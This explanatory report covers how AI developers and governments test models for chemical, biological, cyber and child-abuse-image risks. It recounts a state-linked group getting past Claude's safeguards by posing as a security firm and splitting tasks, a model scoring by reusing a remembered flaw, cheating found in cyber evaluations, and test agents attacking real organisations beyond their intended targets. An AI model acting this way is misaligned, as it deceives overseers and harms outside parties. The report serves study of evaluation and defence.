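An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2. But the reviewers criticised Anthropic for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts, and for not having the chemical and biological assessment independently checked, as it had for some other risks. They also suspected that one automated test gave the model too little computing time, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the resources, although wages and computing are hard to compare. The lack of independent checking seems the most important criticism, because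 outsiders can't tell from a median score whether the experts explored the right scenarios.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. All Things How, a weaker source than Anthropic's own documents, describes it at the time of Claude Opus 4.7 as significant help to expert teams with moderate resources. The July and September documents instead set the threshold at whether the model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is harder to satisfy. In between, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which would come quite close to meeting the older threshold as All Things How reports it.

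### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses levels called High and Critical. In June 2025, Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* reported that the company expected successors to its o3 model to reach High in biology. OpenAI's main worry was "novice uplift", so High covers much the same risk as CB-1. Like Anthropic, OpenAI began preparing safeguards before it had proof that beginners could make a weapon with a model's help.

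OpenAI has put a lot of effort into testing whether its later models refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests for biology, violence and cyberattacks, in which other AI models write the attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which is a fairer test than repeating familiar attacks. In longer conversations, the attackers could change tactics, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

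Subject experts still have to define what counts as harmful help, even though machines can write thousands of attack prompts without them. These tests measure whether Astra refuses, while Anthropic's expert panels measure what a model knows. That knowledge would matter more if someone stole the model and removed its refusals.

### Where classifiers draw the line

How much science a company has to block depends largely on which threshold it is worried about. Someone with basic training who wants a known weapon will eventually ask for things that few honest people need, so experts can identify a fairly narrow set of requests to block. But an expert developing a new weapon asks much the same questions as a vaccine researcher. No classifier can stop the weapon developer without also blocking some of the researcher's questions, unless it has information about who is asking.

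Anthropic's safeguards follow this pattern. In chemistry, it monitors conversations but blocks only "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content", so it doesn't block most knowledge that has both harmful and harmless uses. In biology, it decided to restrict dual-use research for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that neither had reached CB-2. It didn't apply these wider restrictions to weaker models such as Opus 5. The experts' view that Mythos-class models could save a specialist meaningful time therefore matters in practice, whether or not a model officially reaches CB-2.

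Experts can sort examples for the classifier to learn from. They know which alarming-sounding questions are routine in a hospital laboratory and which ordinary-sounding ones only make sense as part of a weapons project. Suppose they sort 1,000 questions and find 100 that are clearly dangerous, 700 that are clearly harmless and 200 that could be either. If only two of those 200 came from attackers, blocking them all would turn away 198 honest users. Virologists can describe that trade-off accurately, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worth making. Experts may also disagree about the sorting, as the chemists' scores of 3, 3 and 0 suggest.

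Companies can avoid part of the problem by treating some users differently from others. Anthropic can exempt approved users from its classifiers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Honest researchers have to apply for an exemption, and flagging misses attackers who haven't yet done anything suspicious.

### Is tacit knowledge still the main barrier?

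Experts disagree about how much this matters because they disagree about what stops people from making biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks AI companies and policymakers overrate written knowledge. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet factory that received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon. Producing the weapon still took five years and required the institute's scientists to work alongside the factory's staff.

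She also argues that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of tips that a chatbot could learn. Some of it is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. Some is unconscious, so an expert couldn't write it down. A weapon also requires many stages beyond the first, each with its own skills, and somebody has to fit them all together. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring, and the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point".

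Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this argument creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models can put into words most of what a determined person needs to succeed.

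Each side's best evidence has limits. Staff at the Soviet factory had no adviser they could consult at any hour, and they were trying to produce a weapon on a scale that a terrorist might not need. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote but didn't have a beginner try it. The bomb-maker's case shows that one person can learn difficult techniques without a mentor, but living material is less predictable than a chemical reaction.

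Others who think the barrier is falling sometimes mean different things. The Belfer Center says that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. An interview published by 80,000 Hours, with a section called "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier", discusses AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria and worked in the laboratory. That result is scientifically impressive, but it is stronger evidence of what a skilled team can now design than of whether a beginner can do the work.

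The trial in Cambridge fits neither side's account very well. Growing cells was supposed to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and this was the task where chatbots most clearly helped. The chatbots helped much less with assembling DNA because they got the details wrong, even though much of the knowledge it requires can be written down. Whether a task relied on tacit or written knowledge was therefore a poor guide to where a model would help.

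This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models than its main result suggests. Part of the problem was the chatbots' bad advice about DNA sequences, which a more knowledgeable model could improve, whereas it would do little about beginners' clumsiness in the lab. Models have since become strong at sequence work. In September 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 equal to the best people in the American labour market on a short sequence-design task. A similar trial with newer models could well find a larger effect.

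Hong and colleagues didn't test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about fitting the stages together, so their results don't refute it. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, and let participants do the tasks separately. She is probably right that a lone beginner would struggle to complete a whole weapons programme. That is a less convincing reason to think tests of single stages have little value, since a group that already has most of the necessary skills may lack only one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), an earlier public test of dangerous knowledge, similarly defended its questions on the grounds that knowledge can help people get round other obstacles, which may shrink as laboratories automate more of the work.

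### Why chemistry has less public evidence

Most of the evidence above is about biology. The main exceptions are Amazon's study of written plans and the 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government. All five types of automated test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 were biological, and only three chemists rated the model. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red-teaming for Opus 5. Nobody appears to have published a chemical counterpart to Hong and colleagues' trial.

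Developers probably put biology ahead of chemistry partly because of how they define the problem. Anthropic concentrates on weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. Unlike a chemical, a disease can spread from person to person, so a company with only enough specialists to study one field properly will start with biology. Chemical attacks may still be more likely, and a test designed around the largest disasters can miss an attack that would kill dozens of people.

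Safe substitutes are harder to choose in chemistry than in biology. A biologist can practise on a harmless virus that behaves much like a dangerous one, but the reactions and precautions that make work with a toxic chemical difficult are often the same ones that make it dangerous. A safe version may therefore leave out the part a tester most wants to measure. Much of the relevant experience is also in military and government laboratories.

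An article in TIME argues that AI companies neglect chemical and explosive attacks, and that someone who tries to plan one today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later. This seems plausible as a reason to monitor users, but weaker as a forecast, because biological weapons require different skills. The article also points out that companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand who poses these threats, and hiring more chemists would not provide it.

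## What can governments add to developers' knowledge of cyberattacks?

Hiring experts gives AI developers much more of the knowledge they need to test for cyber misuse than for chemical misuse. Security researchers publish most attack techniques, anyone can download much of the software that attackers target, and the big AI developers employ people who are good at breaking into it. A developer can test whether a model can attack a web browser by giving it a copy of the browser and watching what it does.

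A computer can often check whether a cyberattack worked, without an expert's help, but it can't check a plan for making a nerve agent in the same way. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a string of text on a vulnerable server, and the model succeeds if it returns the string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about building the institute's tests, pointed out that a computer can grade this by comparing the returned string with the hidden one.

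Automated grading can still mislead, so someone who knows the field has to read what the model did. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model failed to exploit one of the listed flaws. It then recalled a different flaw in the same software and used that to break in. Astra got full marks because the attack worked, although the score partly reflected its memory. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

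### What governments know about attackers and targets

Intelligence agencies can follow a hacking group for years and may know whom it wants to spy on, how much it can spend and how it reacts when a victim notices, all of which affect how to run a test. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI paper comparing seven models, found that they kept getting better at long attacks as testers gave them more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Whether a model can carry out an attack therefore depends partly on how much the attacker is willing to spend, and a tester without intelligence on the attacker has to guess that amount.

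Governments also keep some software flaws secret. Under a process that the White House published in 2017, US agencies decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for their own operations. The secret flaws would make excellent test material because they are very unlikely to appear in a model's training data. Agencies are unlikely to share them with an AI company, but they could run the test themselves and return a score.

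Models may make it harder for agencies to keep software flaws secret. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If an agency had been saving either flaw, OpenAI could not have known.

The most useful thing governments can add may be knowledge of how critical systems are defended. The disasters that OpenAI plans for include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Estimating how much easier Astra makes any of these requires knowing how banks and power companies detect intruders, and how often they miss them. These companies may tell regulators and security agencies about such weaknesses, but they have good reason not to publish them.

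### How a company might get this knowledge

Developers can exchange information directly with security agencies. CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative with private companies. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice for businesses. The agencies make public very little of what they tell developers in private.

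Agencies can most easily share indicators, such as a network address that a hacking group uses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A developer can use these to search its own accounts for the group. Indicators are much less useful for designing a test, because they don't show how the group chooses its victims or which parts of an attack it struggles with. A description of the group's methods would help more, but it would also be more likely to reveal how the agency learned about them.

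US law encourages the exchange of indicators in particular. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to share indicators and defensive measures with the government and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, with each other. Companies that follow the rules get protection from lawsuits. Sharing is voluntary, but companies that share must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. The Act also provides for agencies to share classified indicators with company staff who have clearances.

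The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time.

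Renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stalled in the Senate. A vote to begin debating the defence bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, for reasons unrelated to cyber. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

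If the Act lapses again, companies could still share information, but without the legal protections, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explained after the first lapse. Losing them would probably make an AI company's lawyers more cautious about reporting what its users do. A lapse would affect test design less, because the Act doesn't require agencies to give developers the intelligence they want. The Act is also harder to apply to a user's conversation with a chatbot than to a malicious file, since most of the conversation may be personal or harmless.

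The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed another channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Banks and electricity companies have had similar centres for years. The plan says the centre would share information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure, so it seems intended at least as much for the operators of power grids and hospitals as for model developers. It could still help a developer if members reported attacks in which criminals had used that developer's model.

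### What companies know that governments don't

Developers see some attacks that governments can't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

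The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test, and split the job into small requests that looked harmless. Claude sometimes hindered them by exaggerating, as when it claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and coordinated with the authorities.

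An agency watching one of the victims might have spotted the intrusion, but it could not have read the attackers' instructions to Claude. Those instructions are valuable intelligence because they show which tasks a professional spying group gives to a model and which it leaves to people. A developer can turn them into test questions the next day, without waiting for declassification.

Some security researchers complained that the report left out the technical indicators others would need to check its claims or look for the same group. The criticism is fair for the public version, though Anthropic may have given the authorities more detail.

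The campaign also shows a weakness in tests of what a model can do alone, since a few human decisions at the right moments can evidently make up for much of the ability a model lacks. GTG-1002 was using Claude against real organisations about seven months before UK AISI reported that any model had completed its simulated attack on a company network without help.

### UK AISI's 32-step network

UK AISI calls this simulated network "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which let testers measure progress even when a model doesn't finish. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would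 take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second network attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

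OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in the first published results, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in UK AISI's May figures.

Ten attempts are too few for a close comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as 3 successes versus 6 would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one couldn't, and this is some further evidence that it had improved.

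Both networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders and little of the software that companies use to detect intruders. The tests also don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

Alarms could change the results a great deal. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 1% chance of getting the attacker thrown out. A model that finishes 60% of the time on the undefended network would then finish about 43% of the time (0.6 × 0.99³²). With a 5% chance per step, it would finish about 12% of the time. A model that knew about the alarms might try to avoid setting them off, so the true effect could be smaller. Security agencies can probably judge better than anyone else which figure is more realistic for a bank or a water company.

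Building such a network takes different skills from writing a capture-the-flag puzzle. Ghanem explained in February 2025 that his team needed several operating systems, firewalls between machines, and imitation industrial controllers. The clues also had to make sense together. For example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is arranged. Networks built to train people tend to teach one weakness at a time. Competitors often post the solutions to public puzzles online, where models can learn them.

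Ghanem said that few people build realistic networks because those who could are busy defending real ones, which he thought was probably a good thing. A government could help by lending some of its own defenders for a few weeks. This would reveal fewer secrets than handing over intelligence reports. Ghanem also said he would probably check a model's ability to avoid detection first. Fourteen months later, UK AISI still couldn't use its networks to measure this ability, though it was planning versions with active monitoring.

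UK AISI's more recent findings are mostly about other questions. It estimated that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, the safeguards on a closed model may give defenders only a few months to prepare.

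### When a test reaches real systems

In one of UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the simulated network. The testers had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. OpenAI counted 19 events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest involving another company's models.

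UK AISI stressed that the agents had not escaped from a sealed environment and that its settings were common practice in such tests. That is not very reassuring, because the agents' internet connection let them reach other systems, and the testers relied on them to obey instructions about which networks to attack and which to leave alone.

ITPro reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. Britain's data regulator said it was monitoring developments closely.

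This sort of mistake can be easier to make when a developer contracts out a test. The developer knows which safeguards are off and the tester knows what the network can reach, so each may assume the other has dealt with the danger. People who are good at attacking systems may also have little practice at containing an attacker that works all night. OpenAI has since promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers, and UK AISI has tightened its own. But tighter controls can also make a test less realistic, for example by stopping the agent from downloading tools.

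### Who judged that GPT-6 Astra was Critical?

OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards for a model at the Critical level, even while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gave the first public sign that Astra might be at that level. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule this out. It announced that conclusion on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

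A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal. "Hardened" roughly means given extra protection against attack. Experts had to interpret the evidence because a program can't be used to determine what counts as "many", "hardened" or "new".

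| Test | Who ran it | Result | What was left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 known flaws in a browser component | OpenAI | 100% | Whether Astra had remembered the answers |
| 20 more recent flaws in the same component | OpenAI | Far more successful attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether one component can represent many systems |
| A browser and an operating system | OpenAI's experts | Working attacks on both | Whether the targets had realistic protection |
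| 226 challenges in real software and hardware | Irregular, an outside security company | 86 solved, none on a fully hardened target | How to square this with OpenAI's own result |

The third test shows most clearly why OpenAI needed experts. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common tools, then supervised without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts realised that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to try again on that release, which took another 12 hours. A program checking only whether the attack worked would have recorded success the first time. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

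Irregular's results are harder to interpret. Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it never broke into a target that Irregular considered fully hardened, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may use a stricter definition of "hardened" than OpenAI does. Outsiders can't compare the targets because OpenAI withheld the products' names and settings to protect systems that may still have the flaws.

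The evidence for the word "many" is also limited. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that Astra could attack "many well-protected systems", but OpenAI's experts had described successful attacks on two. Irregular's findings make the claim more plausible. Calling the model Critical was probably right, since waiting for proof across many more systems would have left it with weaker safeguards in the meantime, but other experts could reasonably have judged differently.

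The main check on that judgement was internal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders provides oversight and makes recommendations to senior management. Irregular supplied outside evidence but didn't make the decision. In August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's abilities, but in its announcement on 1 September it cited no government finding on whether the model met the threshold. The test of Astra that UK AISI published on 28 September measured how often the model carried out unauthorised attacks, not whether it could defeat hardened systems.

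Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard, says in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that AI companies should be doing even more cyber testing than outside evaluators. He rejects some people's suspicion that the companies publicise alarming cyber results to advertise how powerful their models are. The companies have the model and the technical staff, but they don't know what protects a particular power grid. A government agency that does know could run Astra against a copy of those defences and tell OpenAI whether its use of "hardened" was reasonable, without describing the defences.

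Governments could also help OpenAI decide whom to trust with Astra. When asked to build a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra does so 2.4% of the time under its standard safeguards and 92% of the time for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, but attackers can pose as defenders, as GTG-1002's hackers did when they claimed to work for a security company. An intelligence agency might know that such a company is a front even if a developer has confirmed that it exists.

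## Why can testing for sexual abuse images be a crime?

A tester who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may have committed a crime by doing so. In contrast, when OpenAI's experts got GPT-6 Astra to break into a browser, they could lawfully keep the working attack and study it.

A developer can sometimes get an engineer cleared to see secret information, but no clearance gives access to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. Kale works at Carnegie Mellon University and Portnoff at Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. According to the paper, police may hold CSAM, train software on it and generate it to test a model. Reporting hotlines, chiefly the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, may hold it and train detection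 software on it, but may not generate it. With narrow exceptions, AI developers may do none of these things. Only the police can therefore run the most direct test, which is to try to generate CSAM with the model, and they may lack the money or technical skill to do so.

### What US law forbids

The two most important federal statutes are sections 2252A and 1466A of the criminal code. Section 2252A prohibits knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing "child pornography", which is still the legal term. Section 1466A prohibits obscene images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, including minors who don't exist. A tester who saves a model's output possesses it, so these statutes can apply to testing without mentioning it.

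Wholly generated images are harder to classify. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show a minor, reasoning that nobody abuses a child to make them. A year later, Congress replaced it with a ban on computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024), a policy researcher at Stanford, found it hard to see much difference between the two wordings. When she wrote, no court had ruled on whether the new ban was constitutional. She expected the answer to depend on how the image was made and what it shows.

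| Generated image | Likely position under federal law, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Comes from a model trained on photographs of real abuse | Congress can probably ban it, even if the child is invented |
| Shows an identifiable child | Most appeals courts that have considered the question allow a ban, though section 2252A doesn't cover simply possessing such an image |
| Shows an invented child, with no abuse photographs in the training data, and is obscene | Section 1466A can apply |
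| The same, but not obscene | Probably protected speech |

A tester can't see most of these facts on the screen. Two models could produce nearly identical pictures, and possessing only one of them might be a crime. Researchers have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular image models, so a developer that collected its data from the web may not know whether its model belongs in the first row. The tester also can't be sure that a face that looks invented doesn't belong to a real child.

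Kale and colleagues write that intentionally generating CSAM is simply illegal in the United States. Pfefferkorn writes that some images may be lawful if they aren't obscene. That is a more convincing reading of the Constitution, but the exception isn't much use to a tester. An image is obscene if it appeals to a sexual interest that the community considers unhealthy, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. Any output explicit enough to prove that a model is dangerous would probably meet that test. A company relying on the exception would also have to argue its case after prosecutors had charged someone.

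### Why good intentions don't protect the tester

Guilt under Section 2252A depends much more on whether people knew what they had than on why they had it. Pfefferkorn compares knowing possession of photographic CSAM to a strict liability offence, one for which the prosecution needn't prove a bad motive. Receiving or distributing the material carries a minimum of five years in prison.

The statute has a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 18, §2252A*. That suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a team planning to generate hundreds to find out how often a safeguard fails. Another defence covers images that weren't made from real minors, but a developer would struggle to show this for a model trained on billions of pictures.

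Online providers must also report apparent violations of section 2252A to NCMEC, and the Tech Coalition says this includes illegal output from red-teaming. Failing to report can lead to criminal charges and large fines, while reporting too much carries little legal risk. Since 2024, companies have had to preserve the reported material for a year. A company that generated CSAM on purpose would therefore have to describe its own conduct to the authorities and keep the evidence.

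The Tech Coalition's template for such reports explains that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim in the usual sense. This should save investigators time. The template doesn't bind prosecutors. They would probably have little interest in charging a company that was plainly trying to protect children, but an employee might reasonably want a firmer assurance, since the minimum sentence is five years.

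There is some evidence that the legal risk deters companies from testing. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concluded that this risk was hindering red-teaming at mainstream AI companies. The researchers interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, but these included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims, so few of them may have built models. Companies also have an incentive to blame the law when they don't want to pay for testing.

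Thorn's experience is more persuasive because the organisation exists solely to protect children. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, as saying that it would do more red-teaming if it could, "but we don't", because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky. Mithani also found that few companies discuss such tests publicly. Anthropic told her that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but didn't explain how. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal charges.

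Other countries may put the risk on different people. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) analyses German law with the help of two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies. The main offender is whoever generates the image, but an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative can be liable for assisting. Their liability depends mainly on intent, which can include knowingly accepting that a crime may happen. The model's purpose, its content moderation and any features for sharing images can also matter.

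Mojica-Hanke and colleagues wrote about users who want CSAM, but by the same reasoning an employee who deliberately generated it for a test could look like the main offender unless some exemption applied. Testing might also increase the legal risk for the employee's boss, because an executive who releases a model after reading a report that it produces CSAM will find it harder to deny having accepted the risk. Some executives may prefer not to read such a report, although releasing a model without decent moderation could also count against them.

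### Why images of adults are easier to test

Sexual images of adults can be lawful if the person in them agrees, so developers can do some direct testing for non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that CSAM is different because it does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. This distinction roughly matches US federal law, in which the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people for publishing intimate images of adults without consent. But it is too simple, because a woman who discovers that a colleague has been making such images of her has been harmed even if he never showed them to anyone.

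A developer can ask adult volunteers for ordinary photographs, agree with them on what the testers may do and who will see the results, and check whether its model will edit the photographs to make the volunteers appear nude. If it does, it would probably do the same to someone who hasn't consented, because it can't tell the difference from a photograph. Testers can avoid the need for volunteers by using invented adults, but these tests don't show whether the model will reproduce a real person's likeness, which is what makes non-consensual intimate images (NCII) so damaging.

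Tests with adult volunteers reveal little about how a model treats images of children. A model might refuse to undress a woman of 40 and a girl of 8 but misjudge a girl of 16, and these tests would not detect the mistake. Choosing volunteers who look younger raises the legal problem again. Even a request for an invented adult can produce someone who appears to be under 18, so a developer needs a procedure for handling and reporting illegal images before it starts testing with adults.

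Testing a model alone can also miss harm that comes from the product around it. Users of the social network X could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress her in a picture. She would then get a notification with the picture, as an article in Lawfare describes. Someone testing the image model in a laboratory would see the picture but would not see it being used to harass her.

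### What developers can test instead

Because developers can't legally generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they test separately for the abilities a model could combine to produce it. Thorn advises treating a model as capable of making sexual images of children if it can depict both children and nude adults, because image models can combine things they have only seen separately. If a model has both abilities, it is sensible to conclude that it needs strong safeguards. The test doesn't show how easily a user could get the model to produce such images, or whether the safeguards would prevent it.

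Experiments with harmless images give some idea of how well models combine concepts. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blonde. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the model's output showed blondes in glasses, and with 1,000, 1.5% did. In a similar experiment with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards the combination and got it in roughly one in ten attempts after training on only 64 pictures with glasses. A developer that measures only what its model does by default could therefore badly underestimate what a determined user can make it do.

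Developers can try to remove one of the concepts, such as children, from the training data, but automated filters miss some pictures. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, which would leave six million in a dataset that had 100 million. The researchers then trained models on filtered data and tried to generate a child wearing glasses, as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. Users would need only a few more attempts to get such a picture than they would without filtering, though the children in the pictures looked at least six years older.

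Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering out images of children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, which users can retrain. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds. These results are good evidence against relying on filtering alone, but weaker evidence about how often a particular commercial model would produce CSAM, since glasses are common in photographs and a company may also have removed most nudity from its data.

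Developers can also test whether a system refuses written requests. If they run the request filter without connecting it to an image generator, no image can be produced. This shows how reliably the filter catches the kinds of request in the test, but not what the image model would do with a request that got through. The test also needs realistic requests. Kale and colleagues warn that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders write, and most organisations have few real examples. Companies can exchange some through programmes such as the Tech Coalition's Lantern.

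A developer can use hash lists to check its training images for known CSAM without anybody having to look at them. A hash is a digital fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and NCMEC and other hotlines keep lists of the hashes of such images. The developer should remove and report any image that matches. If nothing matches, the data probably don't contain the images on that list, at least in a form the program recognises. No list includes new images, or old ones that nobody has reported.

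A check that finds no photographs of abuse in the training data may also help the company legally, since images from a model trained on such photographs are easier to prosecute. But the check can't prove there were none, and it doesn't test whether the model can combine harmless pictures into something illegal.

Some developers use programs instead of people to grade images, because looking at CSAM can cause lasting psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress disorder. In lawful tests with adult images, this lets a developer check far more output than its staff could stand to view. Automated grading doesn't solve the legal problem, because the company may still possess an illegal image that only a computer has examined. The developer also needs to know how often the grader is wrong about real CSAM. There is no public benchmark for this, and a hotline or the police would have to help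 measure it.

Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop audits that don't need a finished image. A program might stop the model partway through generating a picture, or look inside the model for signs that it connects children with sexual content. If these methods worked, they would remove much of the difficulty. Nobody has yet explored the second method for CSAM, and testing it would again require someone who is allowed to possess real CSAM.

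### What the child-safety bodies can add

Thorn, NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation know far more than AI companies about how offenders behave. In 2024, companies including Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, which hosts image models, committed to Thorn's "Safety by Design" principles. Thorn's advice includes keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and red-teaming within the law. A developer that follows this advice can say it has taken the precautions specialists recommend, but they may not work on a particular model, as Creţu and colleagues' results show.

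The hotlines can tell developers what offenders are now making. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse (*AI CSAM Report 2026*, 2026). It also warned about realistic full-motion video, so testing only still images is no longer enough. But hotlines see what people find and report, which may be a small and unusual part of what exists. Most of the abusive material comes from open-source models, so the hotlines' experience may be a poor guide to an unreleased closed model.

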